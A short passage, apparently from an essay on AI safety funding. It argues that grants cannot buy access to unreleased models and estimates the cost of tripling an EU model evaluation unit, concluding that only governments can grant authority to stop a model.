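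Grants cannot buy access to a company's unreleased models. For example, Apollo says that OpenAI narrowed its pilot, and ten times as much funding would not have changed that decision. An extra dollar is therefore probably more useful to a theory group like Resolution than to another team of inspectors waiting for access to models.

Legal authority is cheap by comparison but harder to get. The European Union could triple its 36-person model evaluation unit by hiring another 72 people. If each cost $250,000 a year, the extra cost would be

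72 × $250,000 = $18 million a year,

or about 1% of all safety spending in 2026. Private donors cannot simply send inspectors to Brussels, and they should not choose the staff of a regulator. They can pay for research on what a good law would require and campaign for legislators to pass it, but only governments can give someone the power to stop a model.
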